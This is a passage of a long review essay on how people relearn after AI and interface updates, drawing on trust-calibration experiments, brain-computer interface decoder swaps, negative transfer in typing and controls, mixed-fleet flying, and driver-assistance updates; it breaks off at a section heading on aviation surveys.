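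The old prompts did better on average on the new model than on the old one, so outdated habits here reduced the improvement but didn't reverse it. A short prompt gives the new model less information than it could use, but it doesn't hide mistakes from the user as the doctor's skipped checks do.

Automatic prompt rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of having the better model. Another group in the experiment used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which a language model silently rewrites each prompt before the image generator receives it. The rewriter often added details that the person had not asked for or slightly changed the meaning, which is unhelpful when the aim is to copy a particular picture. It was not built to translate old prompts for a new model, and a tool made for that purpose might do better.

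### How fast people revise their expectations

To predict how long a relearning period will last, we need to know how quickly people change their minds about an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying orders, with ten trials per task. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

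The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should move a belief. They treated each person's starting belief as if it rested on a number of earlier trials, n. The rule then says that after trial t the belief should move by

(outcome − current belief) ÷ (n + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To estimate n, they asked people beforehand how much one right or wrong answer would change their view. People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required (0.52 of the step).

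Suppose a user is 90% confident in an AI on one kind of case and gives that confidence the weight of ten earlier trials. An update then cuts the AI's accuracy on those cases to 30%. After ten more cases, of which the AI gets three right, her confidence would fall to (9 + 3) ÷ 20 = 60% under Bayes' rule. If she adjusted at half speed, it would still be 75%.

With the payments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a user should stop accepting the AI's answers once her confidence in them falls below 80%. On average, a user who followed Bayes' rule would reach that point after two cases, and one who revised her confidence half as fast would need five. Slow revision therefore more than doubles the time in which she loses money, even though she sees the right answer every time.

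Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. People who believed the assistant was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task believed it was about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next, even though skill at grammar is a poor guide to skill at planning a trip. Biswas and colleagues did not update the assistant, so this is indirect evidence about updates. But if people carry expectations between unrelated tasks, they probably carry at least as much from an old version to a new one that does the same job and looks the same.

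Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed these data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. When people did change their estimate, they moved by an average of 0.95 of the full Bayesian step. The apparently steady learning at half speed is therefore a mixture of large adjustments and no adjustment.

This matters for planning because an average relearning period could describe hardly anyone. Soon after an update, some users may have adjusted almost completely and others not at all, and most of the risk is with those who haven't adjusted. In the reanalysis, people who never changed their estimate in 30 trials ended each task about 30 percentage points away from the assistant's real accuracy, compared with 21 for everyone else, even though both groups had received equally surprising feedback.

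Some of this apparent inertia may come from how confidence was measured. A person whose confidence drops from 80% to 78% may not move the slider, and a bored person may not move it whatever happens. Biswas and colleagues cannot separate these cases from true inertia. They also warn that analyzing only the estimates that changed will tend to make learning look better than it is. In the reanalysis, people were more likely to revise their estimate the further the outcome was from what they expected, so they should learn more from an obvious failure by a trusted AI than from a series of small disappointments.

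### What short online tasks can show

Random assignment makes these experiments good at isolating causes. Researchers can change the error boundary and leave everything else alone, or change the explanations and keep the answers, which no company does when it ships a new version. Of these experiments, Bansal and colleagues' most directly demonstrates that a more accurate AI can lower a team's score. It would be hard to establish this as clearly from a working hospital's records.

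These experiments are poor at measuring how large the problem is or how long it lasts. Wang and Yin's mushroom task took a median of 12.5 minutes and paid $1.80 plus a bonus of up to $1.20. Solomon and colleagues' game took about 25 minutes. In that time a person can learn a rule such as "don't trust it on red items" and drop it just as quickly. Participants don't develop automatic movements or write a department's checklist, which are the adaptations most likely to survive an announcement of an update. The experiments therefore probably understate how long relearning takes.

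Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. Participants had no expertise to fall back on, no colleagues to ask and little reason to care, whereas a professional treating a patient may be much more careful with an answer that looks wrong. Feedback also varied. Biswas and colleagues showed the right answer after every trial, Wang and Yin never showed it, and most real work falls somewhere between. These differences don't cancel in any predictable way, so it would be a mistake to use a figure such as "half speed" to set the length of a trial period in a clinic.

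In a better experiment, people would use an AI in their own work for a few months, and then a random half would receive an update while the others kept the old version. Newcomers would start on the new version the same day. The time that the experienced users who received the update took to catch up with the newcomers would directly measure the relearning period.

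## Prostheses and brain-computer interfaces: experiments with changed decoders

Research on artificial hands and brain-controlled cursors comes closer to such an experiment. A user practises with one decoder for days or weeks, then researchers change the decoder and observe the effect on the same user's movements over the next few minutes.

### How a decoder works and why users have to learn it

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it. Software extracts features from the recording, such as how often particular neurons fire, and the decoder converts these into an estimate of what the user wants to do. Some decoders pick from a list of options, such as left or right, while others estimate a continuous quantity, such as the velocity of a hand (Schaeffer and Aksenova, 2018, *Data-Driven Transducer Design and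 Identification for Internally-Paced Motor Brain Computer Interfaces*). The estimate moves a cursor or prosthesis, and the user watches the result and corrects it.

Prosthetic hands can use muscle signals in the same way. Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour (2019), in *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control*, tested a robotic hand with ten able-bodied people and two men who had each lost a hand. Up to 16 sensors on the right forearm recorded muscle activity. Every 50 milliseconds, the software calculated seven features for each sensor, and the decoder set the position y of each of the hand's five motors:

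y[n] = Σ_d Σ_m h_d[m] · x_d[n − m]

Here x_d[n − m] is the value of feature d, m steps before the current step n, and h_d[m] is its weight in the decoder. The decoder used the last six steps, or about 300 milliseconds. With all 16 sensors, each motor position was a weighted sum of 7 × 16 × 6 = 672 numbers.

The researchers asked participants to move both hands in mirror image while a glove recorded the fingers of the left hand and the sensors recorded the right forearm. They then fitted the weights that best predicted the glove's readings from the sensor readings. This makes the decoder "intuitive", since a user closes the robotic hand by trying to close their own.

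Even so, the decoder starts out imperfect. Sensors on the skin pick up mixed signals from several muscles, and brain implants sample only a small part of the activity behind a movement. The robotic hand also differs from a human one (a single motor moves both the ring and little fingers), and its user can't feel where its fingers are. The training data also come from people who are not yet controlling the device. Their signals change once they see it respond, and Schaeffer and Aksenova report that decoders often perform worse in live use for this reason. Krasoulis and colleagues' decoder explained about 63% of the variation in finger position on movements kept out of the training data, but only 44% for bending the thumb.

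Users can partly compensate by changing their signals. In the live test, each participant tried to match 108 hand postures in six blocks of about three minutes, with a score after every attempt. Nine of the 12 participants, including one of the two amputees, made smaller errors in the last two blocks than in the first two. Their patterns of muscle activity also grew steadily more different from those in the first block.

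Some of this improvement was unrelated to the decoder. All 12 participants also got better at controlling the robotic hand directly with the glove, so they must have been learning the task and the hand itself. Unwanted finger movement is better evidence that they adapted to the decoder, because it decreased with practice under muscle control but not under glove control.

Krasoulis and colleagues found almost no relationship between a decoder's accuracy on recorded data and how well its user controlled the hand. Their study had only 12 participants, so it could have detected only a strong correlation, but they cite similar results for wrist control. An engineer who raises a decoder's accuracy on recordings therefore can't assume that its user will control the device any better.

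### Replacing a decoder that the user has learned

In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) had two monkeys practise with a fixed decoder for up to 19 days. Electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers fitted the decoder while each monkey moved its arm, then restrained the arm and had the monkey use its neural activity to move a cursor to one of eight targets. They used the same 15 neurons every day in one monkey and the same 10 in the other.

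In the 19-day experiment, the monkey's performance levelled off after day 8. By then it moved the cursor accurately from the first minutes of each session. The relationship between neural firing and target direction had also settled, and 14 of the 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction for the rest of the experiment. Ganguly and Carmena call this stable pattern a "prosthetic motor map". When they removed three neurons at random from the decoder's input, accuracy fell by more than half.

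The researchers then replaced the decoder with one fitted to newer recordings of arm movements. The new decoder could predict arm movements about as well as the old one, but the monkeys' control of the cursor got worse as soon as they had to use it. Their control recovered quickly when the researchers put the old decoder back. This happened with both monkeys and on different days. The monkeys received no signal that the decoder had changed, and the test blocks came at unpredictable times.

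Two equally accurate decoders are not interchangeable, because neurons often fire together during natural movement and the data then can't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose that moving the cursor 10 cm requires a decoder output of 10, and that neurons a and b both have an activity of 10 when the monkey makes the matching arm movement. A decoder that calculates 0.9a + 0.1b and one that calculates 0.1a + 0.9b both output 10, so they predict the arm movement equally well.

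With practice on the first decoder, the monkey might learn to reach the target with a = 11 and b = 1, since b hardly affects that decoder's output. The first decoder gives 9.9 + 0.1 = 10, but the second gives 1.1 + 0.9 = 2, and the cursor stops 8 cm short. The two decoders would show no difference in a test on recordings of arm movements, because their outputs differ only for patterns that the monkey learned while using one of them.

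The new decoder was no harder to use than the old one once the monkey had learned it. One monkey practised with both decoders every day, and by day 4 it succeeded on 97.5% of trials with one and 99% with the other. A monkey using a decoder with shuffled weights, which could not predict arm movements at all, still succeeded on 94% of trials from day 3 to day 8.

However, Ganguly and Carmena did not start an untrained monkey on the new decoder on the same day for comparison. It would probably have done badly too, because even a decoder fitted to a monkey's own arm movements takes days to master. The experiment therefore shows that replacing a decoder can make a user lose a skill they have built up, but it can't show that the old skill made the monkey worse than a beginner, as the correction does for the driver with the lane-keeping aid.

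Learning the new decoder did not erase the old skill. Nine of the 15 neurons changed their preferred direction depending on which decoder was in use, while the map for the old decoder changed little. The targets were a different colour for each decoder, so the monkey could tell which one it was using. The result is encouraging for anyone who has to restore an old version after a bad update, but the monkey practised with the old decoder throughout those four days. Someone who has used only the new version for a month may have lost more of the old skill.

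Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, questioned how the researchers measured the neurons' preferred directions. This matters less for claims about updates than for claims about the map, because the researchers measured the drop in control by counting successful trials, which doesn't depend on the neurons' preferred directions.

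### Small corrections and full retraining

If a user loses a skill when the decoder changes once, changing it every day might stop the skill from forming. Ganguly and Carmena tested this by retraining the decoder before each daily session. The monkey's performance varied more from day to day, and no stable map appeared during the experiment. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* (2022) reports a similar result in people whose brain activity was recorded through the scalp. Their activity became easier to classify when the classifier was fixed, but not when it kept refitting itself to them.

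Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, tried a compromise with two monkeys. They adapted the decoder at the start to give each monkey reasonable control, and afterwards only when something went wrong. *Sensorimotor Perturbations to Study Neural Computations of Motor Learning* (Rajeswaran, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that the first adaptation usually took 5 to 15 minutes. The researchers then readapted the decoder only if the success rate fell by roughly 10 to 20% or they lost the signal from a neuron. Each readaptation took 3 to 5 minutes and started from the existing weights.

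One monkey learned 13 decoders in this way and the other learned six. The researchers varied how much help the decoder gave at first, so success rates early in a series ranged from 21% to 86%. The monkeys continued to improve after the initial adaptation and retained their skill between days. With practice, moving an arm at the same time also interfered less with their control of the cursor.

Orsborn and colleagues also tried adapting a decoder each day from a new starting point. The paper, as quoted in Allen Yin's notes (2015), reports that the monkeys could still reach a high success rate, but their cursor movements did not become more precise over time. Practising with one decoder leads to smoother control, so daily retraining had a drawback that a count of successes would not have shown.

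In their review, Dadarlat and colleagues conclude from this work that fully retraining a decoder every day disrupts learning, while occasional adaptation lets users become about as skilled as they would with a fixed decoder. The comparison is somewhat confounded because Orsborn and colleagues' daily decoders also used different sets of neurons, so the monkeys had to adjust to new inputs as well as new weights. Ganguly and Carmena's test is better evidence about retraining itself, because they retrained specifically to vary the weights.

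Frequent change is not always harmful. In *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi, 2020), 20 volunteers controlled a cursor by moving their arms. A map converted eight sensor signals into the cursor's two coordinates. For ten people, the map stayed fixed. For the other ten, it shifted a little at a time towards the directions in which they were moving, and the researchers froze it for the last minute of practice.

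After 18 minutes, people with the adaptive map made fewer arm movements that had no effect on the cursor. They also did no worse at a new task, following a moving target with the final map. The session lasted only about an hour, so it did not test whether they would have kept the skill the next day. But a map that moves towards the user's current behaviour requires much less relearning than a new one fitted to something else, which is consistent with Merel and colleagues' model.

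A decoder that adapts closely to its user may also give the user less reason to learn. Rajeswaran found that information about the task became concentrated in fewer neurons when monkeys practised with adaptive decoders, but not when they practised with fixed ones. A computer model of the learning process suggested that the decoders' adaptation contributed to this. If so, adaptive decoders might make control more fragile, because losing one important neuron would do more damage. Rajeswaran did not test whether control became more fragile, and the fixed and adaptive data came from different animals.

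### Why a frozen decoder fails too

With most brain implants, keeping the decoder fixed doesn't protect a user's skill for long, because the signals change as electrodes shift slightly or wear out and neurons change how they fire. Ganguly and Carmena avoided much of this problem by choosing 10 or 15 stable neurons from the roughly 75 to 100 they could record clearly in each monkey.

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, measured the change over five years in one person, T5, who controlled a cursor through two implants in the motor cortex. They trained a decoder on each of 73 sessions and tested it on recordings from later ones. Two problems appeared as the gap between the training and test sessions grew.

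The first was a constant pull on the cursor, which arises when neurons become more or less active overall. After one or two weeks, the median pull was about 79% as strong as T5's hardest push, enough to make control almost impossible. Software can remove this pull fairly easily by updating its estimate of each neuron's average activity.

The second problem was that neurons changed which direction they responded to. Wilson and colleagues measured the angle between the weight vectors of decoders trained on different data, where 0° means the same pattern and 90° means no overlap. The median angle was 41° within one session and 71° after one or two weeks. The share of variation in intended movement that a decoder could explain fell from 39% to 21%, even with the pull corrected.

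These figures come from running old decoders on recordings, so T5 could not adapt to the faults. In live use he might have compensated for some of them, as users do with any imperfect decoder, but he would have had to keep readjusting as the faults changed.

Some of the change in the signals comes from the users. *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), a review, describes how activity spreads over wide areas of the brain when people first use an interface and becomes more focused as they improve. The review treats this as a reason to recalibrate, since a decoder fitted to a beginner's signals may not suit the same person a month later. The signals of Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys also changed, but in ways that made the fixed decoder work better. Learning driven by a decoder's feedback should usually have that effect, so a developer who detects a change in the signals should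 check whether control has got worse before correcting for the change.

How often a decoder needs changing also depends on the sensor. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (2025) reports that signals from electrodes inside a blood vessel stayed stable for a year in three people and for six months in two others. According to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026), a person with the paralysing disease ALS used electrodes on the surface of the brain to give six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. Both kinds of sensor pick up less detail than electrodes inside the brain, so users who want fewer updates may have to accept a simpler device.

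### Recalibrating without disturbing the user

In standard recalibration, the user stops what they are doing and moves towards targets on request, so that the software can match each signal to an intended movement. Wilson and colleagues compared two alternatives that recalibrate using data from ordinary use.

One approach keeps the old decoder and changes its input. The software finds the main patterns in the new signals and rotates them to line up with those from the day the decoder was trained. If this works, the decoder receives roughly the same input as it did then, and the user can go on as before. But the software never checks whether the cursor is going where the user wants.

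Wilson and colleagues' method retrains the decoder by inferring the user's targets from the cursor's path. If the cursor moves steadily towards a corner of the screen and the user clicks there, that corner was probably the target. The software estimates the most likely sequence of targets and how likely each one is to be correct. It then refits the decoder so that its output for the recorded signals points towards those targets, giving more weight to targets that are more likely to be correct.

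This kind of retraining can preserve a user's compensations. Suppose a decoder pulls the cursor to the right, and its user has learned to push slightly left to keep it straight. The recordings then pair "slightly left" signals with a target straight ahead, so the refitted decoder will move the cursor straight ahead in response to those signals, and the user can continue as before. Asking the user to imagine natural movements, with no cursor responding, would instead produce a decoder fitted to signals without the compensation, and the cursor would move left the next time the user pushed left out of habit. The lane-keeping aid's overnight correction had the same effect.

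The two approaches performed about equally well on pairs of sessions close together. Over longer periods, realigning the signals accumulated errors because each correction built on the last, while inferring targets continued to work. In live tests, T5 controlled the cursor for a month without any of the standard calibration exercises. Wilson and colleagues' method also performed well on recordings from a second person reading email and browsing the web on a home computer, although this test did not involve live control.

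*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed record of home use by T15, a participant with ALS who used a speech decoder and a cursor for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute and rated 92% of them as at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself. The speech decoder recalibrated itself continuously in the background, while the cursor needed a short calibration each day.

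T15 also changed how he used the system. He tried to speak aloud at first but later switched to moving his face silently, which took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. In formal tests, silent speech was less accurate than speaking aloud (96.5% of words correct, compared with more than 99%), but he evidently preferred it. A frozen decoder fitted to vocalised speech might have worked poorly with silent speech.

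The researchers also replaced the speech decoder with a different kind of model after about 600 days, and they released new features and bug fixes throughout. Card and colleagues list these updates among the causes of variation in accuracy, together with fatigue, speaking rate, sentence length and topic. The list doesn't show how much of the variation came from faults in new releases and how much from T15 adjusting to them. Accuracy improved over the months as a whole despite the updates. T15 may have had relatively little to unlearn, because the system decoded his attempts to speak and he could read every sentence it produced.

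*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, warns that rapid model updates may destabilise what a user has learned. It adds that when the brain and the decoder change together, researchers struggle to tell which caused an improvement. A stronger language model, which guesses likely words from context, can also raise accuracy without making the user's signals clearer. Researchers could have tested whether T15 needed to relearn anything after an update by switching him between the old and new decoders, as Ganguly and Carmena did with their monkeys, without telling him.

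### From moving a cursor to making a judgement

Two monkeys are enough to show that replacing a decoder can damage control, because each animal served as its own comparison. Control recovered when the old decoder was restored, so fatigue or a bad day can't easily explain the drop. The loss also didn't depend on misplaced trust, since the monkeys had no beliefs about software updates. But we can't estimate from two monkeys how many human users would have the same problem, or how long it would last.

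The relearning times don't apply to software that helps people make judgements. The monkeys practised for about two hours a day and saw the cursor respond continuously. The doctor with the readmission software might see dozens of predictions in that time without learning any of the outcomes. But she can reject a prediction and use her own judgement, whereas a monkey with its arm restrained can move the cursor only through the decoder.

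People with implants don't always adapt as the monkeys did. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* (2022) describes a paralysed woman, NS, whose decoder was meant to identify which finger she wanted to move. She knew which fingers it tended to confuse, but over several weeks her brain signals for those fingers did not become more distinct. She saw only the decoder's final output, after a delay. Dadarlat and colleagues note that continuous feedback lets subjects learn some tasks that they can't learn from success or failure alone.

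The doctor probably has more in common with NS than with the monkeys. Both get an answer after the fact, and both know where the system goes wrong but haven't trained a reflex to offset it. If an update changed which fingers the decoder confused, NS's belief would be outdated, but she would have little or no motor habit to unlearn, and telling her about the change might be enough. Evidence from decoders applies more directly to steering a car or flying an aircraft, where people do train such reflexes.

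Recalibrating from a user's behaviour is also riskier when the software gives advice. A person moving a cursor decides where it should go, so a decoder that learns to follow them learns the right answer, but the doctor doesn't decide which patients will return to hospital. If developers retrained her software to match the predictions she accepted, it would seem familiar to her but would also learn her mistakes about elderly patients.

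## Changed controls and updated driver assistance in laboratories and simulators

In March 1990, an experienced steelworks operator died at a machine whose open and close positions were the reverse of those on the other machines he used. Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents*, suspected that he had carried over a habit from the other machines, where the same movement had the opposite effect.

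The steelworks had not recently updated the machine. The difference was long-standing and staff knew about it, so the operator was not in a relearning period. But when he worked on the other machines, he kept practising the movement that was dangerous on this one. The same problem can arise whenever an organisation runs two versions of a system side by side.

Besnard and Cacitti tried to reproduce the error in an experiment, because nobody can establish afterwards what the operator was thinking. They had 20 students practise a control task until they had completed 108 cycles without an error. Some students then continued with the same keys but with the functions swapped, while the others got a completely different interface on a screen. Although the students knew about the change, those with the swapped keys made 1.8 errors on average, compared with 0.3 for those with the new screen. Errors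 that belonged to the old interface averaged 0.89 with the swapped keys and 0.19 with the new screen.

### Why a small change can be worse than a large one

Besnard and Cacitti argue that people reuse familiar actions because it saves mental effort. This usually works, so they do it whenever a device seems familiar, as it does when its keys have been swapped but look exactly the same. An unfamiliar screen doesn't prompt a practised movement, so the user has to work out what to do.

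*Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces* (Raissi, Dimara and colleagues, 2020) cites an older theory by Osgood that fits this result. The theory predicts more interference when people see the same thing as before but have to respond differently. *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions* (Pennings, Landman and Groen, 2025) lists ten papers, from fields including aviation, linguistics and business, that link negative transfer to tasks that look alike but work differently.

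The harm therefore doesn't rise steadily with the size of the change. If nothing changes, the old action is still right. If two functions swap places, the user easily falls back on the old action, which is now wrong. If everything looks different, the old action hardly comes to mind, although the user may be slow for a while.

This may also explain why participants made the errors despite knowing about the swap. After 108 successful cycles, they may move out of habit before they remember the change, and the familiar keys don't remind them of it.

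The experiment has several weaknesses. The twenty students made few errors in total. The two groups' interfaces differed in more than how familiar they looked, and the screen may have been easier to use than the swapped keys. The experiment also had no group of beginners on the swapped keys, so we can't tell how many of the errors a person with no old habit would have made. On the other hand, the students had practised for only 108 cycles, and a working operator with years of practice probably has stronger habits.

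Besnard and Cacitti base design guidelines on their main finding, that errors are more likely when a new interface does not inhibit the old way of using it. A designer who has to reverse a control could replace a lever with two buttons in a different place, so that the old movement is impossible. This makes sense where the old action would be dangerous, but as a general rule it would make people lose skills that still work. Annett and Sparrow, cited by Pennings and colleagues, found that skill transfer between similar tasks is mostly positive but can be seriously negative when it affects a crucial step.

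The steelworks could instead have changed the odd machine to match the others. That would have permanently removed the inconsistency, but it would also have been an update. An operator who had learned to reverse his movements at that machine would have made mistakes at first, like the driver with the corrected lane-keeping aid.

### How long old habits last on a keyboard

Besnard and Cacitti's averages don't show how quickly the errors fade. *Negative Transfer in the Learning of Typing Tasks* (Kershaw, 2006) followed 102 students for an hour a day over four days. On the first day they typed lists of words on an ordinary keyboard, and on the other three they used one with R and O swapped and F and Y swapped.

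On the first day with the changed keyboard, students took about one second longer than before to type an affected letter correctly. By the third day the delay had fallen to 400 milliseconds. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion each day, it would fall below 50 milliseconds after about five more days of practice. This extrapolation rests on only two figures, but it suggests that swapping four keys can slow people down for more than a week.

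The students presumably kept using ordinary keyboards outside the laboratory, which would have maintained the old habit. A typist whose only keyboard changed might relearn faster. Kershaw also notes that an earlier study by Singley and Anderson found people performing better than their original level after two days of practice. Findings differ on how people respond to a change as well as on how long adjustment takes. In some experiments people notice the change and slow down, while in others they fail to notice and make fast mistakes.

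Kershaw found that students slowed down on average. Skilled typists took as long as unskilled ones to type an affected letter correctly, but they more often hit the key where the letter used to be. Expertise therefore doesn't always protect people when a system changes, because skill with a particular device makes the old movements harder to suppress.

People can also do worse when they return to an old version. Raissi and colleagues interviewed six people about 71 occasions when they had switched from a familiar interface to a new one and then returned. They did worse with the familiar interface than before on 33 occasions, did better on 18, and couldn't remember any change on the other 20. Sixteen of the 33 occasions when they did worse involved keyboards. The French AZERTY layout has A where the English QWERTY layout has Q, so a person trying to press Ctrl+A to select everything can press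 Ctrl+Q and close the program.

Some people had found ways to avoid mixing up the interfaces. One person used mostly keyboard shortcuts on Windows at work and mostly the mouse on a Mac at home. A programmer avoided writing code on a Mac altogether, so that switching back to Linux wouldn't be confusing.

Raissi and colleagues then tested the effect in a laboratory with abstract keyboard layouts. When people returned to the first layout, they did worse on all of it, even if the second layout differed only slightly. The drop shrank as they switched back and forth more often. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys recovered quickly when the researchers restored their old decoder, but the monkeys had practised with it for days. A developer who withdraws a bad update should probably expect a short second period of mistakes, especially from people who were still learning the old version when it changed.

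### Pilots who fly two similar aircraft

Some airlines have the same pilots fly two or more types of aircraft, a practice called mixed-fleet flying. These pilots have far more training than the students in typing experiments, and regulators require them to learn the differences between the aircraft. *Mixed Fleet Flying Between Two Commercial Aircraft Types* (Lyall and Wickens, 2005) tested whether habits from one type still caused errors on the other. PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), an aviation safety briefing, quotes the paper at length.

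An approved programme typically lets a pilot go up to three months without flying one of the types. Lyall and Wickens examined a worse case, in which pilots flew only one type for six months and then had to fly the other without refresher training. They focused on unusual events such as engine failures and missed approaches, where their analysis of the two aircraft suggested negative transfer was most likely.

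The researchers found only a few examples of negative transfer among the many actions they checked, with more after the longer delay. They concluded that flying both aircraft types was quite feasible. This did not surprise them, since the two came from the same manufacturer and had much in common.

Lyall and Wickens also reported that they would have missed many of the differences they found under conventional statistical standards. A looser standard makes sense when a missed problem could cause a crash, but it also produces more false alarms, so some of the few examples may have been due to chance.

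The two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure during take-off, which was one clear source of trouble and led to different procedures for a missed approach. They also had different limits for crosswinds, for take-off in icing conditions and for the height at which pilots disengage the autopilot. Lyall and Wickens recommended making these the same on both aircraft.

Besnard and Cacitti want a changed interface to discourage old actions, which is compatible with the other recommendation even though it seems to be the opposite. Both avoid designs that are almost the same, either by removing the difference or by making it hard to miss. Airlines can often remove the difference by rewriting a procedure, but a developer who has corrected a fault can't make the new version behave like the old one without bringing the fault back.

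*Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying* (Lyall and New, 2005) describes how to choose which differences to test. For pilots flying both the Boeing 767-400 and the 777, Lyall and New separated differences that might have critical effects on a pilot's performance from those with minor consequences. They examined the critical ones using video from a longitudinal study and left the minor ones for procedure and training designers to consider. The method requires a complete list of differences, which is easier to write for two cockpits than for two versions of a learned model.

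Soo, Mavin and Roth (2016), in *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, studied pilots who flew a single aircraft type with different flight decks. They concluded that the pilots were working in two different joint systems.

Switching between versions can also stop people from learning what a normal figure looks like. Australia's transport safety investigators examined a 2009 take-off from Melbourne in which the crew had calculated their speeds using a weight 100 tonnes too low. According to their report, which PRISM quotes, mixed-fleet flying appears to make such errors harder to spot, because a figure that is reasonable for one variant may be wrong for another. The crew lacked a reliable rule of thumb but had no old action to suppress, so this differs from negative transfer. Frequent software updates could have a similar effect if the normal range of a system's outputs shifts each time.

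The pilots in these studies had trained on both aircraft and knew which one they were flying. A driver whose car receives an unannounced update overnight has neither advantage, so the reassuring result from Lyall and Wickens doesn't transfer easily to cars.

### Simulated over-the-air updates

Mason, Gaspar and colleagues (2023) at the University of Iowa studied updates to advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) in *Do Drivers Require Education After Over-the-Air ADAS Updates?* In a driving simulator, 96 people drove with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The drivers then received either pedestrian detection or a feature for traffic jams, without any training.

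*Public Education on Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), a review for Minnesota's transport department, reports that drivers who had used pedestrian detection were more confident that they understood it, and that drivers who had used the traffic jam feature understood it better. Confidence was unrelated to understanding for both features.

Kim's dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (2024), reports the same pattern. It states explicitly that using the collision warning and braking system did not improve people's understanding of it, and that using the driving control system did not necessarily make them more confident. Kim also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and the dissertation seems to describe the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

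The pattern may arise because emergency braking acts by itself. A driver who sees it stop the car for a pedestrian learns that it works, but little about when it would fail. A traffic jam feature takes over part of the driving, so the driver has to find out what it does and what she still has to do.

A carmaker couldn't find the drivers who need help by asking whether they understood an update. Satisfaction also predicted behaviour poorly in Wang and Yin's experiments.

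Kim also studied how knowledge of a familiar system carried over to a new one. Features that worked the same way in both helped people understand the new system, while features that worked differently made it harder to understand. This is the Iowa work's closest evidence of negative transfer, but it concerns what drivers believed about the system, and a driver can hold a wrong belief without acting on it.

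In the second part of the project, the Iowa researchers designed educational material around these gaps in understanding and tested it. According to the university's account, which MnDOT quotes, the material helped when the update was complicated and changed the driver's role. When the update was simple, the material sometimes made drivers less confident that they understood it. That may not be a bad result, since confidence was unrelated to understanding and some drivers may have been overconfident. It isn't clear from the summary whether the drivers who lost confidence had understood the update.

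Toyota's safety research centre sponsored the project, and one of its scientists, John Lenneman, co-wrote the 2023 paper. StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, an article promoting the research, concludes that drivers do not necessarily need education about features that require no action from them, such as automatic emergency braking. A carmaker saves money if that is true. However, the project also had a finding less convenient for its sponsor, that drivers struggled to use the more complicated feature safely without training.

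In *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, Gaspar, Carney and Mason represent a driver assistance system as a network of connected components that includes the driver. They compare the strength of the connections before and after an update, and suggest that the amount of change could show in advance which updates require more driver education.

This may work for updates that add features, but it could miss the kind of change Besnard and Cacitti studied. Swapping a machine's open and close positions leaves the same components connected to the same operator. A measure based on the number and strength of connections might show almost no change, although an experienced operator would be in more danger than after a complete redesign. To catch such cases, the tool would also need to record whether a previously correct action now causes harm.

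The Iowa updates added features rather than correcting a fault that drivers had learned to offset. Participants also had only a simulator session, not months, to get used to that version of cruise control. The results therefore show how people misunderstand a new feature, but offer less evidence about habits that outlast an old one. A simulator study could test the lane-keeping example directly by correcting the aid without warning after several sessions and comparing those drivers with drivers new to it.

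A third part of the project will follow drivers for longer. *Toyota Consumer Education*, from DSRI, the Iowa institute that runs the research, describes a plan to bring participants back for several simulator drives and educate them at different points.

### From errors to accidents

None of these experiments measured crashes or injuries. Besnard and Cacitti counted errors, Kershaw also measured delays, and the Iowa team assessed understanding and confidence. Understanding does matter for safety. The US National Academies cite research by Gaspar and colleagues in which drivers with a good understanding of systems such as adaptive cruise control performed better in safety-critical situations. But an error causes an accident only if nobody catches it in time, and experiments like these don't measure how often errors go uncaught.

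Simulator tests can also miss errors that are rare but serious. Suppose pilots in a simulator handle 100 engine failures and never mistakenly use the procedure from their other aircraft. If the true error rate were 3%, they would still get through all 100 without an error about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%. Real engine failures during take-off are rare, so an airline could operate for years with such a problem before it contributed to an accident.

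This makes a clean safety record hard to interpret. *Is cross-crew qualification delivering its promises?*, an early article on mixed-fleet flying by Learmount and Phelan, reports that Boeing said there was no evidence linking any serious accident to pilots moving between aircraft types. Boeing had a commercial interest in the question, and few airlines had much experience of the practice at the time. But Richard Healing, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, later said in a newspaper article reprinted by PRISM that crashes over the years had provided "more than a few examples" of what happens when pilots revert to old habits.

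## Pilot surveys and accident investigations in aviation

Aviation provides evidence that laboratories can't produce. Surveys record how often automation surprises working pilots, and investigators reconstruct what happened in accidents. But few of these researchers set out to study updates, and much of what surprises pilots comes from systems that never changed and that pilots never fully understood.

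### How often automation surprises pilots

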